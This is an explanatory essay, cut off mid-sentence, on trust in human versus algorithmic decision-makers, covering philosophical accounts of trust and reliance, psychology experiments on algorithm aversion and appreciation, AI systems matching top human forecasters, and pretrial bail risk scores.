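# Trust in human and machine decision-makers, and the case for combining them

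## Trusting a person and relying on a machine

Banks, courts, hospitals and public agencies use computer programs to make decisions that a trained person once made alone, or to advise the person who still makes them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study whether people trust such decisions and whether they should. Much of their work depends on a distinction between two attitudes. *Relational trust* is reliance on someone whom one expects to care, keep a commitment or answer for failure, so that a failure can count as a betrayal. *Functional trust* is reliance on a person or system because one expects it to perform accurately, consistently and robustly. People often have both kinds of trust in the same person. A patient, for example, may count on a surgeon's steady hands and also on the surgeon's concern. When a machine takes over the decision, people can have functional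 trust in it without relational trust.

Suppose that someone asks a bank for a loan to buy a delivery van. A loan officer might read the file and refuse, or a program might compute a risk score from the same file and refuse because the score is above a cut-off. In both cases the applicant, who is the *decision subject* (the person whom the decision concerns), depends on the same technical things: correct figures, a sound inference from income and debts to the risk of default, and the same answer for the next person with the same numbers. The applicant also counts on the officer to read the letter about last year's missed payments, to set aside personal dislike, and to have reasons ready if a manager asks. An officer who never opens the letter has wronged the applicant, who is no better off if a program has no field for letters, although it is then much less clear who did the wrong.

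### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, and disagree about what else it requires. Richard Holton's 1994 account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, says that to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, which one can do while doubting it. People rely in this way on alarm clocks and the weather. Trusting a person means accepting some vulnerability to them and counting on them to be both competent and willing. The disagreement is about what must motivate that willingness. On risk-assessment views, any motive will do, and to trust someone is just to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trusting a person and merely relying on one.

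The usual test for telling trust from reliance comes from Annette Baier. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about, so people often have to leave some of it in the care of others. Someone who trusts in this way can be betrayed, or at least let down, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but a friend who promised to ring and didn't bother has done something worse. Baier's explanation was that we count on the people we trust to act out of goodwill, rather than selfishness or indifferent habit, and feel betrayed when we find that it was missing. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier described trust as a feeling as well as a belief, and said that people notice the feeling mostly when they lose it, for example when they move from a safe neighbourhood to a tense one.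 Karen Jones, writing in 1996, also based trust on optimism about the other person's goodwill, and added that knowing someone is counting on them should itself move that person to act.

Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on a victim's kindness to get the money but does not trust the victim. Holton, who pressed that example, thought the missing element was a *participant stance*, which means treating the person relied on as a party to a relationship, someone towards whom gratitude or resentment would be appropriate. Goodwill also seems unnecessary, because, as Onora O'Neill observed, a patient can trust a doctor for the doctor's professionalism and expect no goodwill. The same is surely true of loan officers, since few applicants suppose that the officer feels goodwill towards them. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, notes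 that most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Jones dropped it too, having decided that a notion of goodwill broad enough to cover every case was "a meaningless catchall" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Katherine Hawley's commitment account of trust does not refer to motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells her example of an office worker who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the leftovers but has no grievance on a day without any. In a second version, the two regularly eat together, they have discussed tomorrow's lunch, and the colleague has said how much they look forward to it. If no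 lunch arrives, the colleague can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. To distrust someone is to believe that they have the commitment but decline to rely on them to meet it. The account suits institutions fairly well. A bank that publishes its lending criteria has arguably committed itself to applying them, and so has the officer who works under them, regardless of any feelings about the applicant.

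A few philosophers doubt that trust is a form of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises the puzzle that people rely for practical reasons but do not trust for practical reasons in the same way. An applicant whom every other lender has turned away has an excellent reason to rely on this bank, but no reason there to trust it. Kelsall argues that a reliance account also cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal, and keeps commitment in the account of trust but drops reliance. This dispute makes little difference to the comparison of officer and program, because a failure is something one party did to another whether the applicant counts on the officer's kindness, commitment to the bank's rules, or accountability for breaking them.

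### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Jones concluded early on that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things with wills, a class in which Jones included firms, government bodies and even "artificial" agents. Ryan (2020) took a stricter position in *In AI We Trust*, arguing against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which in its 2019 guidelines called for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people who design and run it.

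Ryan breaks trust into five components. Someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do the thing, believes it competent, is vulnerable to it, may feel betrayed if it fails, and takes it to act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship. AI satisfies the first three. Ryan argues that it fails the fourth because nobody is betrayed by a computer that won't start, a broken elevator or a dog that tears up the couch. It also fails the fifth. Nothing matters to a program, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and it cannot hold a commitment because only a party that can properly be blamed can do so. People can still predict what AI will do from its track record, which some theorists call rational trust and Ryan calls reliance. Ryan supports this distinction with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff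 properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct quite well, but they would be foolish to trust him. Another worry is practical, that calling a system trustworthy lets the people who built it and chose to use it evade their responsibility.

The part about blame seems the most secure because it does not depend on whether a machine can care. Ryan settles that question fairly quickly, and only for narrow AI (systems built for one task), though this includes loan-scoring programs. A bank cannot shame a scoring model or get an apology from it that involves any sacrifice. The fourth component is less secure because it assumes that disappointment is the most anyone can fittingly feel when an object fails.

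Nguyen denies this, arguing that one form of trust is an *unquestioning attitude*, a settled disposition not to question whether something will do its job. People can have this attitude toward objects. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and react to a bad one with something far sharper than disappointment. Earthquake survivors write that they no longer trust the ground. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, having nothing else to stand on, but tests every step. On a pavement, the same person trusts the ground in Nguyen's sense and thinks about something else. Such trust lets people use ropes, calendars and search engines almost as they use their own hands or memory, so a failure feels like betrayal by a part of oneself. Nguyen does not claim that ropes deserve moral criticism, and offers this as a second form of trust alongside the one that Baier and Hawley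 describe.

In the loan story, this attitude fits the officer better than the applicant. An officer who has worked with the risk score for two years, and now copies its result into the file without thinking about it, trusts the program in this way. The applicant, who has just been refused, is probably questioning everything.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, defends ordinary talk of trusting technology, with qualifications. People say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route and don't trust the robot vacuum to clean the flat, and Viehoff asks which concept of trust would be best for them. A good one should separate trust from reliance, help to explain why people act and cooperate, fit how people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Neither Nguyen's account nor its rivals, which base trust on goodwill or commitment, is better overall on these criteria.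 Nguyen's account has trouble with people. The citizens of Königsberg supposedly timed part of their day by Immanuel Kant's walk, and since Baier this has been the textbook case of relying on someone without trusting them. By Nguyen's test, however, they trusted Kant as soon as they stopped checking. The rival accounts have trouble with machines, where it matters a great deal whether someone using a tool is still watching it.

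Distrust is the deciding consideration for Viehoff. If a machine is the wrong sort of thing to trust, it is also the wrong sort of thing to distrust, and a critic can say only "I would rather not rely on it". That is a weak objection when the technology is hard to understand, a large company runs it, and the people it affects have little choice but to accept it. Viehoff thinks that being able to distrust such systems, and say so, is probably worth the risk that some people will trust them too readily, but concedes that this is partly an empirical bet.

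There is little evidence on how far the word "trust" misleads people. Viehoff cites work by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought it made sense to assess the trustworthiness of AI agents were no more likely to hold those agents fully morally responsible. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to evaluate three scenarios. The label made no significant difference to those judgements, although "trustworthy" raised some scores on a questionnaire about accepting the technology. This is some reassurance against Ryan's worry, but not much, because a few minutes with a set of guidelines is little exposure compared with years of advertising.

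A third position is that talk of trusting a machine is really about the people behind it. Ryan accepts this, arguing that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff. Sanford Goldberg similarly argues that when a phone fails, the anger people feel is at the manufacturer. Nguyen has two answers. The first is that makers no longer fully understand or control some of what they make, including machine-learning systems. The second is that whether to trust a particular object can be separate from any question about its maker. A climber with an old rope wants to know what the rope has been through, not whether the manufacturer had good intentions.

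Interviews suggest that people who deal with AI decisions also consider the people behind the system. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven decision subjects, of whom five had applied for jobs, one for access to services and one for a loan. Both groups put more weight on the other humans involved than on features of the software. Developers talked about whether clients trusted the development team, sometimes before the system existed. One job applicant said that trusting a system and trusting the people who use it went together, and that those people should at least tell applicants that they use one. Several interviewees valued official certification of AI systems, but mostly if they trusted the issuer. A sample of fourteen people, recruited partly among colleagues and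 friends, cannot show how common these views are, but it offers some evidence that the third position reflects how people think about trust and is not just a philosopher's refinement of ordinary speech.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "trust". In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner allows a "predictive" sense in which people trust a car to start or ice to hold. This is reliance plus a belief about the outcome, and it leaves people open to disappointment but not to betrayal. It is close to functional trust, and Ryan objects only to calling it trust. Whatever the terminology, replacing the officer with a program does not remove relational trust from a loan decision, because the bank can still make commitments and break them. The trust moves from an officer the applicant meets in person to an organisation, which may be harder to reach and question.

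### How psychologists measure trust

Psychologists have mostly studied what people believe about whoever they trust, rather than how to define betrayal. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) identified three such beliefs: ability, benevolence and integrity. McKnight and colleagues later proposed counterparts for technology, which they viewed as having no will or moral agency of its own. In a 2004 paper on automation, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they also gave it three bases. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) match the three schemes roughly as follows.

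| Trust in a person (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | Trust in a technology (McKnight and colleagues) | Trust in automation (Lee and See) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: has the skills for the task | Functionality: has the capability | Performance: operates reliably and well |
| Integrity: is honest, just and consistent | Reliability: operates consistently | Process: works in a way that suits the user's goals |
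| Benevolence: means well, and not only out of self-interest | Helpfulness: is useful to the user | Purpose: what the designers intended it for |

The bottom row of the table changes from goodwill to usefulness and then to someone else's intention. This reflects the philosophers' dispute over trust and reliance. Under Lee and See's third basis, for example, the user already has to consider the designers' intention.

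Choung and colleagues examined whether ordinary people separate these beliefs when they think about AI. In April 2021 they surveyed 640 US adults, with quotas for gender, age and race, about consumer "smart technologies". Respondents rated statements such as "Smart technologies care about our well-being" (benevolence), "Smart technologies are truthful in their dealings" (integrity) and "Smart technologies work well" (competence). The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found two groups rather than three. The six benevolence and integrity items formed one factor, which they named human-like trust, and the five competence items formed another, functionality trust. Functionality trust averaged 3.64 and human-like trust 3.27.

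They also examined how each kind of trust affects people's intention to use the technology. In their model, trust affects intention only indirectly, by making the technology seem more useful and by improving people's attitude to it. The strength of each route is the product of the links along it. For functionality trust, the route through usefulness is .38 × .22, or about .08; the route through attitude is .31 × .65, or about .20; and the route through usefulness and then attitude is .38 × .53 × .65, or about .13. Before rounding, these add up to a total effect of .42, meaning that people one standard deviation higher in functionality trust were about 0.4 standard deviations higher in intention to use the technology. The total effect for human-like trust was .36.

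The result supports the distinction between two kinds of trust, though less firmly than the labels suggest. The two scores correlate at .75 and share a little over half their variance, so someone who thinks a device works well usually also credits it with decent intentions. Choung and colleagues estimated the two effects in separate models, so the larger figure for functionality (.42 against .36) cannot show that it counts for more when both are considered together. They saw no clear difference in the overall pattern. The data are correlational, and the products were low-stakes ones that people buy and can stop using. Someone refused a loan by a program did not choose the program, and would presumably care more about the honesty items than a person setting up a smart speaker.

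### When a person and a machine share a decision

Lee and See subtitled their paper "Designing for appropriate reliance", and appropriate reliance does not always mean more trust. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the decision-maker is on the case at hand. The bank's program might predict correctly for 95 in 100 salaried applicants but for only 65 in 100 of the self-employed. An officer who then gives its score the same weight for everybody trusts it too little with the first group and too much with the second, even if the weight is about right on average.

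People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation despite evidence, or one's own knowledge, that it is wrong. For example, the officer has read the letter and knows that the missed payments were a clerical mistake, but refuses anyway because the score is high. The officer keeps what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude even when there is reason to question the score. *Algorithm aversion* is preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Psychologists have studied it mainly through forecasting tasks. The opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, is giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person.

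*Hybrid decision-making* covers any arrangement in which a person and a machine both shape the decision. It takes three main forms:

- Advice: the program supplies a score or a recommendation, and the officer decides.
- Review: the program decides, and the officer checks the result and can change it.
- Division of cases: the program settles the clear applications alone and passes the rest to the officer.

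An *override* is a decision by the officer that departs from the program's recommendation. *Human oversight* is the wider power and duty to understand, check, override or stop an automated system. People usually hope for *complementarity*, in which the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard. If the officer alone gets 80 decisions in 100 right, the program alone 85 and the two together 83, the program has improved the officer's decisions, but the bank would have made fewer mistakes by using the program alone.

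Managers seem to want AI involved in decisions, but with humans keeping most of the weight. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a pair of surveys of managers in hiring and performance review, cites earlier work by Haesevoets and colleagues in which managers would accept giving an AI system about 30% of the weight in a decision. In the first survey, of 111 managers, those who trusted AI more gave it more weight. A fixed share is easy to understand but rather odd by the standard of calibration, because it gives the program the same weight for the salaried applicants it judges well as for the self-employed ones it often gets wrong.

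People subject to a decision may not want a human and a machine to make it together. One job applicant told Vereschak and colleagues that the decision should belong entirely to one or the other, because when both are involved nobody has defined the human's role or settled whose view has priority. The complaint is fair for many real arrangements, and anyone defending a hybrid has to show that the person in it contributes something. There are four main arguments that the person does.

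The most common argument for combining people and machines is that people catch machine errors. An officer may notice that the program has counted the same debt twice. This raises accuracy only if the officer and the program make different mistakes and the officer can tell which is right when they disagree. Otherwise, bad overrides cancel out the benefit of good ones or make decisions less accurate overall.

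A related argument is that people can handle unusual cases better than programs can. A program that learned from past loans may have seen few applicants whose income stopped for a year because of a kidney transplant, but an officer can reason about how a transplant affects earnings. However, almost every file has something unusual in it if one looks, and an officer who treats each oddity as an exception will lose the program's consistency.

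Responsibility is a different kind of reason to involve a loan officer, and it holds even if the officer never improves a decision. A person must answer for a refusal because a program cannot. An officer who signs the refusal letter can answer for it only if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise; without those, they are only there to take the blame for the bank.

The last argument is that people want to be heard when a decision is made about them. An applicant who has explained the missed payments to a person with the power to change the answer may accept a refusal that they would resent if it came straight from a score. The hearing has value to the applicant apart from its effect on the outcome, though probably only if it sometimes has an effect. An applicant who learned that the officer always enters what the program recommends would have been better off with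 the program alone, because the officer was only pretending to listen.

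## Forecasting: people against formulas

The claims that people catch a program's mistakes and handle unusual cases better are both about accuracy, and psychologists have tested them longest in forecasting. Forecasts are a good test because they can later be checked against what happened, such as whether a student graduated or a prisoner on parole reoffended.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to make such forecasts. In clinical prediction, an expert judges each case from its facts. In statistical prediction, a formula derived from past cases combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on subjects that included academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better overall. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes later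 research. The largest review it describes is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, published by Grove and colleagues in 2000. Formulas were 10% more accurate on average, and they outperformed the human judges far more often than the reverse.

Ten per cent is not a huge margin, and in many of the studies the two methods did about equally well. But when they tie, the formula is the better choice because it costs almost nothing to run once somebody has worked it out. People came to place functional trust in formulas because of this record of results.

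### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas in these studies were mostly simple. A linear formula multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, and statisticians normally calculate the weights that best fit past cases. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that this step is often unnecessary. "Improper" linear models, in which someone picks the weights roughly or makes them all equal, also tend to predict better than experts.

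Formulas that weight the same facts differently can make nearly the same predictions. Suppose a university predicts students' success from a test score and earlier grades, both converted to the same scale, and the two correlate at .5. One formula counts them equally, while another gives the test score double weight. The two sets of predictions correlate at .98, so the formulas rank applicants in almost the same order. Choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the chance of success matter much more than the exact weights. Experts are good at both, but worse at combining the facts into a prediction.

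One reason is that people are inconsistent. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, but an admissions officer who reads a file on Monday and again on Friday may rate it differently because of tiredness, mood or whichever file came before. One can treat the officer's forecast as the sum of a steady policy, which depends only on the facts in the file, and random variation, which has nothing to do with the outcome. Then:

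accuracy of the officer = accuracy of the policy × √(share of the variance in forecasts that comes from the policy)

Accuracy here means correlation with the outcome. If the policy, applied consistently, would correlate .50 with students' success, and 36% of the variance in the officer's forecasts is random, the forecasts' actual correlation is .50 × √.64, or .40. Applying the policy inconsistently reduces the officer's accuracy by a fifth.

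Dawes had evidence for this from formulas that researchers fitted to an expert's own past judgements. Such a formula usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did. It contained only the expert's policy, so its advantage presumably came from applying that policy consistently. But applying a bad policy consistently doesn't correct it. A formula with a wrong weight repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas several officers would at least make different ones.

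### The broken leg

Treating everything outside the policy as noise also discards any real insight the expert had. Meehl recognised this and gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's past habits gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula and predict an evening at home.

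The example is convincing because the new fact is certain and nearly settles the question. The formula leaves it out because too few people in the data will have broken a leg on the day of a film for a statistician to estimate a weight for it. Every formula has a finite list of inputs, so it will always leave out some decisive fact. A rule that nobody may ever override a formula is therefore wrong in principle.

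Most reasons for overriding a formula are much weaker than a broken leg. A reviewer might notice that an applicant seemed nervous at the interview, or that the essay showed unusual determination. Such facts shift the odds slightly, if at all, and the formula may already account for them through a related measure. If a formula gets 85 out of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, each override either corrects one of its 15 mistakes or spoils a correct answer. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct mistakes, so the reviewer has to be more selective when the formula is better. A perceptive reviewer might correct 10 of the 15 mistakes but also override one in five of the 85 correct forecasts, which makes 17. Accuracy would then fall from 85% to 78%.

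Reviewers may also get little chance to learn this, because a university that rejects an applicant against the formula's advice never finds out how that applicant would have done.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites five earlier studies to support the claim that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. It cites two others for the exception that large adjustments can help when the forecaster meets Meehl's demanding condition of having important information that the algorithm lacks.

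### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

If formulas usually forecast better, people who want accurate forecasts should use them. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out when people refuse to. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. For each in a series of real past students, they saw eight facts, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same facts.

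One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw the model's results for 15 students, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

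In the second experiment, all 206 people saw both sets of results, and the payment rule varied. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, the task changed to ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, rather than between the model's and their own.

The model was better in all five experiments. Its predictions of students' success had a correlation of .53 with the actual outcomes, compared with .16 for the participants' predictions, and the participants made 15% to 29% more error. On the airline task, they made 90% to 97% more error than the model. Of the 741 people who saw both perform in practice, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen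 the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had watched the model beat the human, although the difference among them was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment.

Seeing human mistakes did not have the same effect. In the first experiment, confidence in the model on a five-point scale averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in one's own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that was not significant. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected to place about 17 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had tried the task expected about 8. The true figure was about 2, and the model's was 6. Expecting less of themselves did not make people significantly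 more willing to use the model instead.

There was little relational trust in the laboratory to explain this. Participants mostly chose between the model and themselves, and in the last experiment the human was an anonymous stranger who owed them nothing. The ratings participants gave afterwards are a better clue. They thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but worse at weighing information consistently. They seem to have accepted the consistency argument and bet on the human anyway. Perhaps a mistake seems less predictive of the next forecast when the forecaster might learn from it. In the student task, they also rated the human better at detecting exceptions, although the human forecasters had exactly the same facts as the model and so had no exceptions of the broken-leg kind to detect.

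### Letting people adjust the forecast

The 2016 follow-up tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had some control over its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, 73% chose it, and when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

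People chose a model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles is small compared with the typical forecast error of 17.5.

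A third experiment, with 818 people, had two rounds. The researchers assigned each person a method for ten forecasts and told them how they had done, then let them choose a method for ten more. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
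| The model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| The person alone | 24.5 |

People picked their own methods, so the groups in the table may have differed in other ways. But the kind of adjustment each person could choose was assigned at random, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors than those offered unlimited adjustment. The result is disappointing by the standard of complementarity, because limited adjustments did not differ significantly from the model alone. The participants' judgement added nothing measurable, as one would expect when they had no information of their own. The benefit of allowing adjustments was that people used the model at all. People who could adjust it in the first round were also more willing to rely on it entirely in the second (30% against 12%), although those who could not adjust it had received no feedback on forecasts of their own.

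This is useful advice for a manager whose staff ignore a good forecasting tool, but it provides very little human oversight. If people can move a forecast by only two percentiles, they can't do much harm, but they also can't correct a serious error, such as when the formula doesn't account for a broken leg.

### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency in six experiments. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final answer. The weight they gave the advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 60, hears 80 and settles on 65 has given the advice a weight of 5/20, or .25. Ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.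 The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among people who made forecasts for a living, and their accuracy suffered as a result.

These results conflict less with algorithm aversion than the names suggest. In their main comparisons, Logg and colleagues did not show people an algorithm making mistakes. The control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies hadn't seen the model make mistakes either, and most people in them also chose the model. Aversion appeared after people had seen the model's errors.

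The experiments also differed in what they compared the algorithm with. Most of the aversion experiments compared it with the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overvalue, whereas the appreciation experiments mainly compared two outside advisers. In an additional experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 2,014 participants were offered either an algorithm's forecasts or another person's to replace their own, with the same stated average error. When participants couldn't adjust the forecasts, 46% accepted the algorithm's and only 21% accepted the other person's. So people can prefer an algorithm's forecasts to a stranger's and still prefer their own to either. The measures differed too, since someone who gives advice a weight of .25 keeps most of the control they would lose by accepting it in an all-or-nothing choice.

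Trust is poorly calibrated both in people who favour an algorithm before they know anything about it and in people who drop it after a few mistakes. The first group trusts it only because it is called an algorithm. The second group has some evidence, but judges the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than those of human forecasters.

### Forecasting contests in 2026

Meehl's formulas needed many similar past cases, so for a long time human experts made the forecasts about wars, elections and markets. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected testable predictions from specialists and reported in 2005 that they had barely beaten chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who were reliably better, and called them superforecasters. They now compete with systems that use large language models to research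 a question and estimate a probability.

The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, against a team of the best automated ones, or bots. Typical questions in the first half of 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the Pros, where zero would mean a tie:

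| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than nine times in ten. The best people still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, though they had taken nine the season before. Bots also vary a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots have drawn level with the Pros.

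In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Results are similar on ForecastBench, a standing comparison on which calling everything a coin toss scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, claims only likely parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

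Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *Not So Fast* that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also pointed to the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes doubting in 2025 that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but thinking them close a year later, after starting to work with a company that builds such systems.

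These results weaken the argument that a person should have the final say on a forecast. The broken-leg case depended on a fixed list of inputs, but a system that reads today's news can find out about the professor's leg. The person's remaining advantage is unpublished information, such as what a colleague said in a meeting. On public questions with an answer due in a few months, an ordinary person who overrides one of the best systems will probably make the forecast worse. Even the Pros are only about level with the best bots, so there is little reason to let them overrule one.

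Equal accuracy is a better argument for averaging the human and machine forecasts, because where their errors differ, they partly cancel out. Averaging fits the preference for combining superforecasters with AI in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, but it gives the person a fixed weight in the answer rather than a veto.

People may keep more of an advantage on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but considers it unsettled whether this extends to conditional ones. Conditional questions are harder to score because the condition often never occurs, but they are closer to what decision-makers want to know.

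In forecasting, the arguments from responsibility and from being heard give little support for letting humans make the final decision. A forecast of Tesla's deliveries doesn't judge a person who has a right to explain themselves, so the case for human control rests almost entirely on accuracy. Harford gives a different reason for people to keep forecasting, which is that they learn from it. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. A ministry that buys its probabilities from a machine may get better numbers, but its officials will have thought less about what could go wrong.

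## Bail: judges who are given a risk score

After the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble until then. Ruling on guilt and choosing a punishment are not part of this decision. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, require cash bail, or order detention. Defendants who cannot pay cash bail often stay in jail.

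A bail risk score is a forecast about a person who may want to be heard, but the hearing may not give them much chance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city where judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing starts. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, the judge typically asks no questions, and the hearing lasts less than five minutes. The alternative to a risk score may therefore not be a judge who listens patiently.

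### What goes into a score

More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine factors, which cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. According to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, the PSA's designers seem to have estimated the weights from past cases and then rounded them to whole numbers. Like most of the scores that courts use, the PSA is therefore closer to the simple formulas that Meehl studied than to modern machine learning.

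The PSA rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation. Those rules depend partly on how much risk the county will tolerate, a political choice that statisticians cannot derive from the data.

The predictions are better than chance but not very good. Researchers often measure their accuracy by comparing pairs of defendants, one who went on to misbehave and one who did not, and counting how often the first had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found figures between 64% and 73% for six pretrial tools.

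The risk score is only advice to the judge. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the public defender asked for release without payment. The court official called it "a close call", followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and released the defendant.

### Forecasts about people in jail

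The best-known argument for using such predictions comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges'. The comparison is difficult because when the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have missed a court date. This is called the *selective-labels problem*, and lenders face it too. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company on small loans, where he could check the program's predictions for people who had received a loan but not for those the loan officers had refused.

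If jailed defendants had been released, they might have behaved differently from released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the record leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because similar cases went to different judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100 who are similar on average. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 released, as under the strict judge, and court records show how each of them behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to simulate the results under a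 range of assumptions.

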